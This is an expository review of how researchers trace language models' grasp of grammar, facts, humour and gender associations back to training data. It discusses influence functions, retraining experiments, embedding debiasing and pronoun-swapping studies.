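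The most influential examples for a humorous text are probably humorous themselves, so if the humorous examples in this dataset were more offensive on average, the comparison would show the same pattern even for a model that ignored offence. The average offensiveness of the humorous training examples would have been a fairer baseline. The study also did not retrain the model without the offensive jokes to check its influence estimates, which can be a weak guide to the effect of removing data, as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes. It examined a classifier's predictions and its fine-tuning data, so it does not show how an internal direction formed.

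No published study appears to have traced a language model's humour direction to the training text that formed it, but some of the tools exist. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how to screen fine-tuning examples for their likely effect on a character trait by measuring how far each one departs from the base model's activations along the trait's direction. Researchers could try this with humour, but it would cover only fine-tuning, and a model has probably learned what a joke is long before then.

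To test the role of pre-training, researchers could first build a direction from matched sentences, such as the fairy-tale pun and its version with "tick", and use interventions to confirm that the model uses it. They would then train one model without joke collections, another without verse, lyrics and pronunciation guides, and a third with the same amount of unrelated text removed for comparison. If the first model could still distinguish puns from damaged puns and the second could not, the evidence would favour verse, lyrics and pronunciation guides, most of which aren't humorous, over joke collections as the source of the concept.

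## Grammar and facts: testing attribution where the source is known

Nobody knows where a model learned about humour, so nobody can check a claim that certain web pages taught it. Attribution is easier to test on grammar and simple facts, because researchers can list the relevant sentences in advance, such as those that contain "himself" or mention both Paris and France. They can then train a model without those sentences and see what it fails to learn. If an attribution method can't find the sentences when a model does depend on them, there is little reason to trust its results for humour.

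### Early hopes and doubts

Grosse and colleagues gave the best early reason for optimism in 2023. In the shutdown example, they saw a change from shared phrases in a small model to a shared theme in a large one, and they saw the same change in programming, mathematics, role-play and text in other languages. If influence scores follow meaning in large models, they might reveal sources of a concept that keyword searches would miss.

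One of their findings did not fit this picture well. A training text had almost no influence if the words of the answer came before the words of the question. They also searched only part of the pre-training data, and they checked their scores against the proximal Bregman response function instead of retraining models without the highest-scoring texts. So they could not tell whether the scene with the ship's computer affected the assistant's answer.

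Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models on mixtures of examples and tested whether several methods could identify the examples behind a given answer. One mixture contained 20 harmful examples and 230 harmless ones. When the Llama 2 model gave a harmful answer, the gradient-based methods picked out a harmful example at most 7.3% of the time. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts succeeded 97.7% of the time.

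The comparison is less damning than it looks, because Li and colleagues decided beforehand that examples of the same kind as the answer were the influential ones, which suits a method that looks for resemblance. They also fine-tuned models on the examples each method selected, and those chosen by resemblance gave better results on two of three datasets. But they did not remove the selected examples from the full training set to see what the model could no longer do.

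One of their explanations for the failure is also weak. They argue that parameter changes are a poor guide to behaviour, because fine-tuning on harmful examples moved the parameters about as far as fine-tuning on harmless ones, yet only the harmful examples made the model dangerous. But an influence score depends on the direction of a change as well as its size, so two changes of equal size can have very different scores. Their other explanations, poor approximations of the Hessian and training that never fully converges, are more serious. Still, neither study included a case where retraining had already established the source.

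### Isolate, verify, recover

Sindlinger and colleagues built such cases in November 2026. They split a corpus into sentences with some property and a base corpus of sentences without it. They trained a full model on the whole corpus and a filtered model, with the same initial parameters, on the base corpus alone. Then they tested both models on pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". If the full model gave the correct sentence a higher probability and the filtered model did not, they inferred that the full model had learned this case from the removed sentences. After this check, they computed influence scores for the full model and counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed set.

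A sentence may have a high influence on "The boy hurt himself" merely because it helps the model predict "boy" or "hurt". To isolate the choice of "himself", the researchers subtract the influence on the incorrect sentence. If s⁺ is the correct sentence, s⁻ the incorrect one, and 𝓘(z, s) the influence of training sentence z in favour of s, then the influence contrast is

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z) = \mathcal{I}(z, s^+) - \mathcal{I}(z, s^-).$$

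Suppose, with invented numbers, that "The boy was hurt in a fall" scores 0.20 for the version with "himself" and 0.19 for the version with "herself", a contrast of only 0.01. "The king blamed himself" might score 0.12 and 0.03, a contrast of 0.09, so it now ranks higher. "The queen blamed herself" follows the same rule of agreement, but it makes "herself" more likely, so its contrast could well be negative. The contrast therefore measures support for one word in one sentence, which is narrower than support for the rule. In the largest model, about 96% of the reflexive sentences that the best method retrieved used the same reflexive as the test pair.

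The models have the GPT-2 architecture, with about 125 or 356 million parameters. Sindlinger and colleagues trained them from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text, and trained a further model on Wikipedia for facts. They chose four grammatical phenomena:

- Existential "there" allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars".
- A reflexive must agree with the right noun. Many test sentences put a misleading noun closer to the verb.
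- Wh-island effects rule out "Which ran girls?" as a version of "Which girls ran?"
- Negative polarity items such as "anymore" need a word like "not". "I'm playing anymore" is ungrammatical for most speakers.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested facts by having the model choose the right answer from a list, such as the country whose capital is Warsaw. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings of the question. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both entities in it. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of them, unless that entity appeared in 30,000 sentences or more.

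The table gives the results for the largest models. Guessing would score 50% on the grammatical pairs and almost nothing on the facts. A case is "lost" if only the full model gets it right and "gained" if only the filtered model does. Precision is the share of the ten highest-contrast sentences that had been removed, measured on lost cases with the best influence method.

| Property | Full model (%) | Filtered model (%) | Cases lost | Cases gained | Precision (%) |
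|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1 | 91.3 | 69 | 1 | 86 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0 | 54.0 | 33 | 1 | 51 |
| Wh-island effects | 58.7 | 44.5 | 191 | 49 | 50 |
| Reflexives | 75.0 | 49.9 | 354 | 103 | 30 |
| Facts, openly licensed text | 18.8 | 15.1 | 52 | 30 | 35 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5 | 17.3 | 261 | 158 | 26 |

Filtering reduced the model to near guesswork on reflexives and negative polarity items. It hurt performance much less on existential "there", which has the best precision. The 86% is based on just 69 of 1,000 test pairs, because the filtered model still got most of the others right. Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some sentences, and in a hand check it caught only 78% of those it should have. The model may also have learned much of the pattern from other constructions. Either way, the model could learn most of what it knew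 about "there" without the sentences that were so easy to find with the scores.

The factual results are noisier. Without the filtered sentences, the model trained on openly licensed text lost 52 facts but gained 30. The filtering may explain some of the gains. For example, with Warsaw gone from the training text, it no longer competes with Prague as the model's answer for the capital of the Czech Republic. But Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model per condition and shuffled the sentences differently each time. Some of the gains and losses are therefore probably due to chance, and no attribution method can trace a difference caused by shuffling to particular documents.

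### When a keyword search does better

Even a precision of 26% is far above chance, since the sentences about any one fact are a tiny part of the text searched. Among the influence methods, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical phenomena and TrackStar did best on facts. The keyword search BM25 recovered reflexives with 100% precision, equalled the best influence method on wh-island effects, and did worse on everything else.

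BM25 was almost certain to succeed on reflexives, because Sindlinger and colleagues chose the sentences to remove by searching for the reflexive words themselves. Subtracting the "herself" sentence from the "himself" sentence cancels every word they share and leaves a search for "himself". A perfect score therefore shows that BM25 found the word, not that it found the texts from which the model learned agreement. "The king himself was late" counts as a success, although it doesn't describe who hurt whom. For a property that amounts to the presence of a word, though, a keyword search is the better tool and needs less computation.

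The same subtraction makes BM25 do worse on facts. "Paris is in France" minus "Paris is in Germany" leaves "France", and a search for "France" mostly finds sentences that don't mention Paris. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone. They also cite Chang and colleagues (2025), who found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving texts that state a fact.

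Outside an experiment, there is often no incorrect sentence to subtract. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked nearly as well as subtracting the incorrect one for existential "there", wh-island effects and facts, but much worse for reflexives and negative polarity items. A study of humour would also need a contrast, because searching for the sources of the fairy-tale pun without subtracting the version that ends in "tick" could easily return pages about fairy tales.

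If influence scores identify the text a model learned from, they should also identify more of the removed sentences for pairs the model learned than for pairs it didn't. They generally did, but the gap was rather small for reflexives and wh-island effects. In those cases, part of the score probably reflects the wording of the test sentence, whether or not the model learned anything from the matching texts.

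The top results for facts look even worse at first. With K-FAC and the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences ranked among the ten most influential mentioned only one of the two entities, and only 19% mentioned both. About 22% were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame their scaling, which gives every sentence's gradient the same length, so a single name counts for more in a very short text. Other influential sentences matched only the relation, for example by mentioning another country's capital.

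The scoring is also stricter than the filter, because it counts a sentence that mentions only one entity as a miss even if Sindlinger and colleagues removed it. They removed such sentences because Nadkarni and colleagues (2026) found that deleting only the sentences with both entities did not fully stop a model from learning the fact. Some of the apparent misses are therefore sentences of a kind that earlier retraining had linked to learning facts.

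### Sources that contain no instance

Most of the misses on grammar were also related to the phenomenon. For "The boy hurt himself", a high-scoring sentence might resemble "The boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive but connects "boy" with a masculine pronoun. For reflexives, precision was higher in models trained on less text, and Sindlinger and colleagues think larger models draw on more related structures. That fits the increasing abstraction that Grosse and colleagues reported.

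The filtered model also trained on sentences like "The boy hurt his knee" but still scored at chance on reflexives, so these sentences are not enough on their own. They may still have helped the full model, and removing them from its training data would test this.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, did this for 15 grammatical phenomena. They trained five models, each with 67 million parameters, on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For every test pair they computed the margin m, which is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one. Their measured quantity was the average of

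$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}.$$

This is similar to the influence contrast, because the influence on a difference is the difference of the influences. It also gives more weight to pairs on which the model is wrong or unsure. They ranked all the training sentences by their influence on this quantity, set aside those that a filter marked as direct evidence, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then trained new models without these 60,000 sentences and, for comparison, others without 60,000 random sentences of matching length and word frequency.

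Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 phenomena and all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It was also larger than the loss from removing the 60,000 sentences BM25 ranked highest. The effect was fairly specific to each phenomenon. Removing a phenomenon's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 points when the sentences came from another phenomenon's list. This is much better evidence than a plausible-looking list of top texts, because the scores predicted the results of retraining.

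The label "indirect" is not fully reliable, however. Dai and colleagues give "It is not positioned to compete with those products" as indirect evidence for agreement between "this" or "those" and a noun, but the sentence contains that construction. Their filter missed it because "products" was not on its list of nouns. A better example of indirect evidence is "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which was influential for test sentences in which a reflexive refers to a subject containing a relative clause. It has the reflexive and the agreement but no relative clause. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample of the 60,000 by hand, so the share that is actually direct evidence is unknown.

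The largest losses also tended to come from phenomena that the models had barely learned. On questions with words like "ever", the original models were right only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing. In such cases, removing text may have changed the models' preference for certain test sentences more than any grasp of grammar, particularly because the pairs used for ranking and for testing came from the same templates.

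Dai and colleagues left the direct evidence in the corpus when they removed the indirect evidence, so their experiment doesn't show whether indirect evidence is enough by itself. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) tested this with phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" goes with a plural noun. The corpus of 100 million words had 2,448 sentences with such phrases. A model passed a test item only if it ranked the correct phrase above all four damaged versions, such as "a five beautiful days", so guessing would pass 6.25% of items. Models trained on the whole corpus passed about 70%, and models trained without any of the 2,448 sentences still passed 47%.

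An imperfect filter could explain such a result, so Misra and Mahowald tested what would happen if their search had missed as many as 300 instances. They put 300 ungrammatical variants, such as "a five beautiful days", into another corpus in place of real ones. The models did not learn the variant to any notable degree, so a few hundred overlooked sentences probably don't explain the 47%.

To find the source, they also removed related constructions from the training data. Models trained without phrases such as "a few days" and sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go", which treat a plural amount as a single thing, gave the unseen phrases clearly lower scores. Removing a larger amount of unrelated text had much less effect. Removing "the beautiful five days" and similar phrases made almost no difference, although a search for similar text would surely rank them near the top.

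Another source was a statistical tendency in the corpus, where adjectives followed "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numerals did. When Misra and Mahowald removed text until the two were equally common in that position, the unseen phrases again became much less likely. The ratio is a property of more than half a million sentences together, so a method that scores sentences one at a time cannot identify it as a source.

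Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, got more discouraging results. They inserted invented words into 16 million words of Wikipedia text and varied how directly the surrounding sentence revealed the word's grammar. In a test of whether a wug "has devoted herself" or "himself", the most direct evidence was the correct test sentence. Less direct evidence used the same structure with other words, as in "is painting herself", and the least direct used a different structure, as in "judges her work". Each kind of sentence appeared up to 100 times.

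The small model learned from the direct evidence. For four of the seven phenomena, it also learned, more slowly, from sentences with the same structure but different words. The gender of reflexives was one of the three for which it didn't. It mostly failed to learn from sentences with a different structure, and for transitive verbs it got worse the more often it saw them. Oba and colleagues think it had learned which words may follow the invented verb and ignored the structure of the sentence.

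This conflicts with Misra and Mahowald less than it seems to. "A beautiful five days" consists of familiar words in a rare arrangement, so a model can combine what it knows about similar arrangements. The gender of a wug is new information about a new word, and the model can learn it only from sentences containing that word. The invented words were also unusually uninformative, because each was a single artificial symbol without an ending. When Oba and colleagues instead used pronounceable nouns with a normal plural "s", models scored more than 80% on questions of number before seeing the nouns in any training sentence. Their training corpus was also about a sixth the size of Misra and Mahowald's, so the failures may not occur in large models.

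A text can influence the model without having the property, so finding such a text is not always an error. "The boy hurt his knee" may have led the model to choose "himself", and the retraining by Dai and colleagues makes that more plausible. "Buenos Aires, October 23." could make "Buenos Aires" a more probable answer to any question about a city. The sentence would then explain the answer without being a source of the fact, so it should matter to a researcher who wants to know why the model gave that answer, but not to one who wants to know where the fact came from.

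Sindlinger and colleagues count both useful indirect evidence and irrelevant text as misses, so their precision figures can't distinguish the two. Telling them apart would require removing the top-ranked sentences that mention only one entity, keeping those that mention both, and checking whether the model still learns the fact.

### Whether humour and gender meet the conditions

Sindlinger and colleagues set two conditions for their test. A filter must be able to separate text with the property from the rest, and the model must learn the property from particular examples that have it, not from a combination of texts that lack it. They admit that the second condition is an idealisation, and the results for "a beautiful five days" show that it can fail badly even for a narrow point of grammar.

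Knock-knock jokes come close to meeting both conditions. They have a fixed opening that a simple filter can find, and a model is unlikely to learn the whole routine from other text. Puns are much harder to filter. Zangari and colleagues found that language models confuse puns with near-jokes, so a filter built on such a model would leave some puns in the corpus and delete many sentences that contain none. If models learn which words sound alike from verse and misspellings, puns also fail the condition that particular examples carry the property. Being funny meets neither condition, because no filter can find it reliably and readers disagree about what is funny.

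Obvious gender words such as "she" and "he" are easy to find, but removing them would not remove the concept, because first names, job titles and descriptions of clothes also carry information about gender. A filter broad enough to catch them all would delete so much text that the two models would differ in far more than gender. Sindlinger and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem with facts, so they kept the sentences that mention only a very common entity such as France, which is still far less common than "she" or "he".

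Small parts of the concept of gender are easier to test. Researchers could invent a name for a character, add sentences to the training data that refer to the character as "she", and check whether influence scores recover those sentences when the model later chooses "herself". That would show how a model that already has the category of gender learns the gender of one name. To test the category itself without deleting most of the corpus, they could swap "he" and "she" in selected documents, which changes the evidence about gender but not the amount of text.

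## Gender in word embeddings and small models

Swapping "he" and "she" in a corpus would change the evidence about some of the things people call gender and barely touch the evidence about others. Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, draw on linguistics and sociology to separate them. Slightly regrouped, their distinctions give four senses:

- Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words must agree with. The word for "flower" is masculine in Italian and feminine in German.
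- The gender of a person referred to belongs to somebody in particular. In "Liang saw herself in the mirror", the pronoun marks it.
- An association links gender to a word that does not state it. Many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" picture a woman.
- Gender identity is a social concept, which covers how people understand their own gender and which genders a society recognises.

The pronoun used for a person can differ from that person's gender. For example, some men who perform in drag are called "she" on stage and "he" off it. Words such as "son" and "mother" carry gender even when they don't refer to a particular person. "Every son loves his parents" uses "his" because of the word "son". Researchers usually build a gender direction from words of this kind.

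### What a direction from "she" to "he" measures

A word embedding gives every word in a vocabulary one fixed vector, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) scored the gender bias of a word w as

$$\vec{w} \cdot (\vec{he} - \vec{she}),$$

with all vectors scaled to the same length. In an embedding of English Wikipedia, "manager" scores 0.06 and "nurse" −0.10, so the direction captures associations reasonably well.

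Comparing a word's embedding with those of "he" and "she" can also pick up grammatical gender. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, used the Italian words for "he" and "she" and found that the masculine noun "secolo" (century) scored 0.073 and the feminine noun "zuppa" (soup) scored −0.079. "Zuppa" leans towards "she" about as much as "nurse" does in English, presumably because feminine nouns appear with feminine articles and adjectives.

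Gonen and colleagues tested that explanation by changing the training text. They changed the words around each noun to masculine forms in Italian and to dictionary forms in German, left the nouns unchanged, and trained new embeddings. This removed the influence of grammatical gender, provided the software caught every pair of forms. An early version missed that "delle" is the feminine of "dei", and such words are frequent enough that the embeddings still picked up the nouns' gender from them. Removing the gender direction from the finished vectors worked much worse. Nouns of the same gender were more similar than nouns of different genders by a larger margin in Italian than in English, and this method closed only about 17% of that gap. The influence comes from a pattern of grammatical agreement spread over the whole corpus, so no list of influential documents would have identified it.

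In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) studied Spanish and French word embeddings. They fitted one direction to words like "man" and "woman" and another, for grammatical gender, to thousands of ordinary nouns. The two directions overlapped, with a cosine of 0.389. After they subtracted the overlap, Spanish words for objects fell near zero on the first direction, while "enfermero" and "enfermera" (male and female nurse) stayed on opposite sides. In newer models, whose activations depend on the whole sentence, the result also depends on the sentences used for fitting. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) conclude that fixed templates give a purer grammatical direction than sentences from Wikipedia. Templates removed more grammatical gender from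 nouns in all six combinations of model and language, but Wikipedia sentences did better on the paper's main combined score in three of the six.

A word embedding cannot represent the gender of the particular person a name refers to, because "Elizabeth" has the same vector whoever Elizabeth is. A language model could infer it from context, but may not. In an example from *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), the prompt stated that Elizabeth's pronouns were he/him/his, but the model still wrote that Elizabeth was a girl, because the name's association with girls outweighed the stated pronouns.

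Gender identity fits a single direction worst, because a line has only two ends. A word could score near zero because it has nothing to do with gender, like "spoon", or because it names a gender that is neither male nor female, and the score doesn't distinguish these cases. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher object in *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) that many studies assume from the start that there are two genders, tied to sex. For example, Bolukbasi and colleagues deliberately kept the link between "she" and ovarian cancer while removing the one between "woman" and "homemaker".

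Hafner and colleagues gave 16 language models openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and compared the probabilities of different endings. The most probable gender term was always "a man" or "a woman", partly because both phrases are very common, so comparing gender terms with random nouns is more informative. In one model with 2.85 billion parameters, "nonbinary", "transgender" and similar terms were all less probable than a typical random noun such as "windscreen". *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) similarly found that nearly all the models tested tended to replace pronouns such as "xe" and "ze" with "he" or "she".

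### Bias that survives removal of the direction

The gender direction captures only part of a word's gender associations. Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed reducing bias by subtracting the component along this direction from every supposedly neutral word, so that "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original embedding and used an algorithm to sort their treated vectors into two groups, without giving it any information about gender. The groups matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before treatment. A classifier trained on 1,000 treated words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. A second method trains the embedding so that most gender information ends up in one removable entry. With this method, the groups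 matched the original bias less often (85.6%), but the classifier was more accurate (96.5%).

Subtracting one component hardly changes the distances between words. "Nurse" moves away from "she" but stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher" because they move with it.

The words in these tests were extreme cases. The female list included "bra" and "breastfeeding" and the male list "rookie" and "training camp", so the algorithm may have separated clothing and childbirth from sport. But the pattern also held for ordinary professions. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the number of male-biased words among its neighbours fell only from 0.747 to 0.606 after debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh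 and Pilehvar, 2025) found a similar mismatch in later models, where some debiasing methods lowered bias in a model's outputs but increased the gender information in its activations.

The training text that moves "nurse" towards "she" may not be the same text that places it near "receptionist". A researcher who traces only a word's position along the gender direction to training data may therefore miss the text that determines which words are near it.

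### Removing newspaper articles

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, traced an association to individual documents and checked the result by retraining. They measured it with the Word Embedding Association Test. For a word c, let g(c) be its average cosine similarity to eight male words ("he", "son" and so on) minus its average similarity to eight female ones. The score is then

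$$B = \frac{\text{mean of } g \text{ over science words} - \text{mean of } g \text{ over arts words}}{\text{standard deviation of } g \text{ over both}}.$$

A positive score means science words are closer to the male words than arts words are. A document's contribution is the score of the full embedding minus the score of an embedding trained without that document.

Estimating this for more than a million documents was feasible because their embedding method, GloVe, is so simple. It first reduces the corpus to a table X, in which X_ij counts how often word j occurs near word i. It then minimises

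$$\sum_{i,j} f(X_{ij})\,\left(w_i^\top u_j + b_i + c_j - \log X_{ij}\right)^2,$$

where w_i is the vector of word i, u_j is the vector of word j as a neighbour, b_i and c_j are offsets, and f gives more weight to common pairs.

The table is a sum of one small table per document, so removing a document is a subtraction. Brunet and colleagues also treated the neighbour vectors and offsets as fixed when estimating the effect. Each word vector then solves its own least-squares problem, which has a single minimum, much like the mean of ten numbers. The Hessian falls apart into one small block H_i per word, and the new vector is approximately

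$$\tilde{w}_i \approx w_i - \frac{1}{V} H_i^{-1}\left[\nabla L(\tilde{X}_i) - \nabla L(X_i)\right].$$

Here V is the number of words in the vocabulary, L is the loss for one row of the table, and X̃_i is row i without the document. For the larger of the two corpora, the full Hessian would be about 86 million by 86 million, while each block is 200 by 200. The score also depends on only 32 words, so the other vectors need no update.

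To check the estimates, they removed groups of 10 to 10,000 documents with the largest estimated effects, trained five embeddings without each group, and compared them with ten trained on the full corpus. They removed groups because the effect of a typical single document is too small to distinguish from the variation between random seeds.

| | Simple English Wikipedia | *New York Times*, 1987–2007 |
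|---|---|---|
| Documents | 29,344 | 1,412,846 |
| Words | 17 million | 976 million |
| Entries per word vector | 75 | 200 |
| Score on the full corpus | 0.96 | 1.14 |
| r² between estimates and retraining | 0.986 | 0.995 |

Each r² is based on only ten groups, all from the extremes of the ranking, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the estimates are for ordinary documents. The controls are more persuasive. Across the gender test and a second test, on whether musical instruments are more pleasant than weapons, 38 of the 40 chosen groups changed the score significantly, compared with 2 of 36 random groups, about as many as chance would produce. On Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten documents with the largest estimated effect cut the gender score by 40%, compared with 4% for ten documents chosen by a simpler calculation from word counts. The chosen documents also affected a different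 embedding method, word2vec, where removing 10,000 *New York Times* articles, less than 1% of the corpus, lowered the score from 1.35 to 0.11.

Most of the influential articles had the effect their subjects would suggest. Obituaries of male astronomers strengthened the association, while "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" weakened it. Some of the most influential articles contained only synonyms of the test's science and arts words, so a search for the words themselves would have missed these articles.

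Removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed the score, but those articles may not be the main source of the newspaper's association of science with men. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their groups. Vectors of rare words change easily when a few documents are removed, and this shifts an average over eight words. The attribution therefore correctly identifies articles that affect the score, but the score may be a poor measure of the wider association. A test with a fresh set of science words would have helped to settle this. The experiment also doesn't show where the distinction between "he" and "she" came from, which can presumably be learned just as well from the remaining 1.4 million articles.

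### How a gender unit forms

Of these studies, only *The Birth of Bias*, by van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), follows that distinction as it develops. They trained a small recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, for 40 passes through about 90 million words of Wikipedia, using three random seeds. At successive checkpoints, they fitted a linear classifier to the network's input vectors for 82 word pairs, such as "he" and "she" or "son" and "daughter", holding back a fifth of the data for testing.

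Accuracy reached about 85% by the end of the first pass and settled near 93% after three. Meanwhile, the information became concentrated in a single entry of the vectors, called the gender unit. A classifier that used only this unit began at chance and reached about 90% after four passes. A classifier that used everything except this unit did as well as the full classifier at first, then got worse and fell behind the single-unit classifier during the second pass. The most informative unit kept changing for roughly the first 30% of the first pass. After that, it remained the final gender unit, although the network took much longer to arrange the words along it.

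The unit mainly separated female words from everything else, rather than placing words on a neutral scale from male to female. The information that marked male words was spread over the other entries. Van der Wal and colleagues think male is the network's default, so it predicts a feminine word only when there is explicit evidence for one.

They also measured how 54 occupations lined up with a gender direction, and argue that a network must represent gender before it can extend gender to words like "nurse". Their measurements partly support this order. The occupations' bias scores grew fastest in the first half of the first pass, well before the gender unit had finished forming, but the earliest scores mostly reflected how common a word was. The scores began to match the share of women in each occupation in the United States only after the network had settled on its gender unit, reaching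 a correlation of about 0.4. A recognisable stereotype therefore appeared after the first signs of a gender representation, but while that representation was still developing.

To test whether the network used this information, the researchers repeatedly found and removed the best remaining gender direction in the input vectors. They tested the network's behaviour by comparing its internal states for sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" with those for versions about a man and a woman. Three rounds of removal almost eliminated the bias in this test and barely harmed the network's text predictions. A single round reduced the female bias of occupations in the input vectors but increased the male bias, as would be expected if one unit carries mostly female information.

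The evidence linking the bias to the training text is weaker. "Nurse" acquired its female bias earlier than "receptionist", and it occurs more often in the corpus (783 times against 66) and more often near female words. These are correlations, and no one tested for causation by retraining the network without the sentences about nurses.

Testing how filtering the training data changes a model's gender associations would need many training runs. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (Tang and Jiang, 2022) compared five versions of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. Across 923 professions, the bias scores of any two versions correlated at only about 0.6, and scores for single professions kept changing after the loss had levelled off. If "nurse" became less associated with women in one filtered model, the seed could easily be the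 reason.

### A model that read only Jane Austen

Training a model on a single source is one way to be certain where its concepts came from. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a 12-layer language model from scratch on seven works by Jane Austen, about 740,000 words in all. The model imitates her style, but its text soon becomes incoherent. They then trained sparse autoencoders with 3,072 features each on the model's sixth and twelfth layers, and report features for themes including gender, class and duty.

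These features must have come from Austen's novels, because the model was trained on nothing else. Tracing them to Austen therefore explains very little, since the corpus has no other text to compare with hers. A model trained on Trollope, or on shipping reports, might also have a feature for "he". The experiment can show that less than a million words by one author are enough to produce features that respond mostly to sentences about men or women. To learn more, researchers would have to divide the corpus, for instance by leaving out one novel at a time or swapping the pronouns in half of the novels, which would take little compute with a model this small.

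The labels depend a good deal on the researchers' choices. Mahran and Simbeck wrote a list of 11 concepts, collected 318 sentences to represent them, and recorded which sentences activated each feature most. They named a feature after a concept if at least four of the feature's top ten sentences belonged to that concept. No feature could be labelled "irony", however prominent irony is in Austen, because it was not on the list. The threshold is also low enough that, if the 11 groups were equal in size, a feature whose top ten sentences were random would get a label about 9% of the time.

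The strongest gender features are well above that level. All ten top sentences for one feature in the twelfth layer came from the "male" group, and seven of the top ten for the best "female" features came from the "female" group. Even these features might respond to something as simple as the word "his", since the study did not test sentences about men that lack male pronouns and titles. The evidence for duty is weaker, because among the highest-ranked features it appears only as a secondary label, on a feature whose main label is emotion.

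The paper's abstract lists class among the concepts it recovered, but class is missing from the highest-ranked features in both layers. Mahran and Simbeck suggest that the model represents class more diffusely, and add that its marginal place mirrors the way Austen keeps class in the background and shows it through money. On that reading, no result could have counted against the claim that the model reflects its source, because a strong class feature would also have been taken as a reflection of the novels.

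## Occupational gender stereotypes in open language models

The common explanation for a language model's stereotypes is that they reflect how often words appear together in its training text. If "nurse" appears near "she" more often than "engineer" does, the model should portray nurses as women more often than it does engineers. Several developers now publish models with their training data, so researchers can check this explanation on corpora of trillions of words.

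The explanation has a strict version and a loose one. In the strict version, the model copies the proportions in its training data, so if 30% of the gendered words near "plumber" are female, about 30% of the plumbers it writes about are women. In the loose version, it copies only how occupations rank by their share of women, so a larger share of its nurses than of its plumbers are women, whatever the overall share of women. The evidence is fairly good for the loose version and poor for the strict one.

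### Replacing "he" with "she"

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation by changing the pronouns in the training text. Pythia is a family of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They saved each model at 154 points during training, so they could return to a late point and repeat the rest of the training on altered text. They did this with four models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For the last 21 billion tokens, or 7% of training, they replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones and changed nothing else. With the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried making the change over 63 billion tokens, or 21% of training.

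They then ran two stereotyping tests on the models. Their version of WinoBias measures how often a model gives the stereotyped pronoun for an occupation the higher probability. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype, and measures how often the model gives that sentence the higher probability. On both tests, a score of 50% should indicate no bias.

Stereotyping fell on both tests for all four models. On WinoBias, the 6.9-billion-parameter model ended up favouring the counter-stereotypical pronoun. On CrowS-Pairs, scores fell most in the larger models, which had started out more biased. The models predicted ordinary text about as well as before, so a general loss of ability does not explain the drop in stereotyping.

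This is good evidence that the pronouns caused the difference, because the altered and original runs started from the same parameters and otherwise used the same text in the same order. The change only replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones, but a general preference for "she" would not explain the reversal. A model that always chose "she" would score 50%, not less, on a test with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female occupations. The replacement may have had more effect on male-dominated jobs, because sentences about carpenters had more masculine pronouns to replace than sentences about nurses.

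The experiment is less informative about where the stereotype came from. The models had finished at least 79% of their training before the pronouns changed, and late text may affect a model's outputs more than early text does. Replacing pronouns can still change a stereotype at that stage, but the original stereotype may also have depended on names and job descriptions, among other things.

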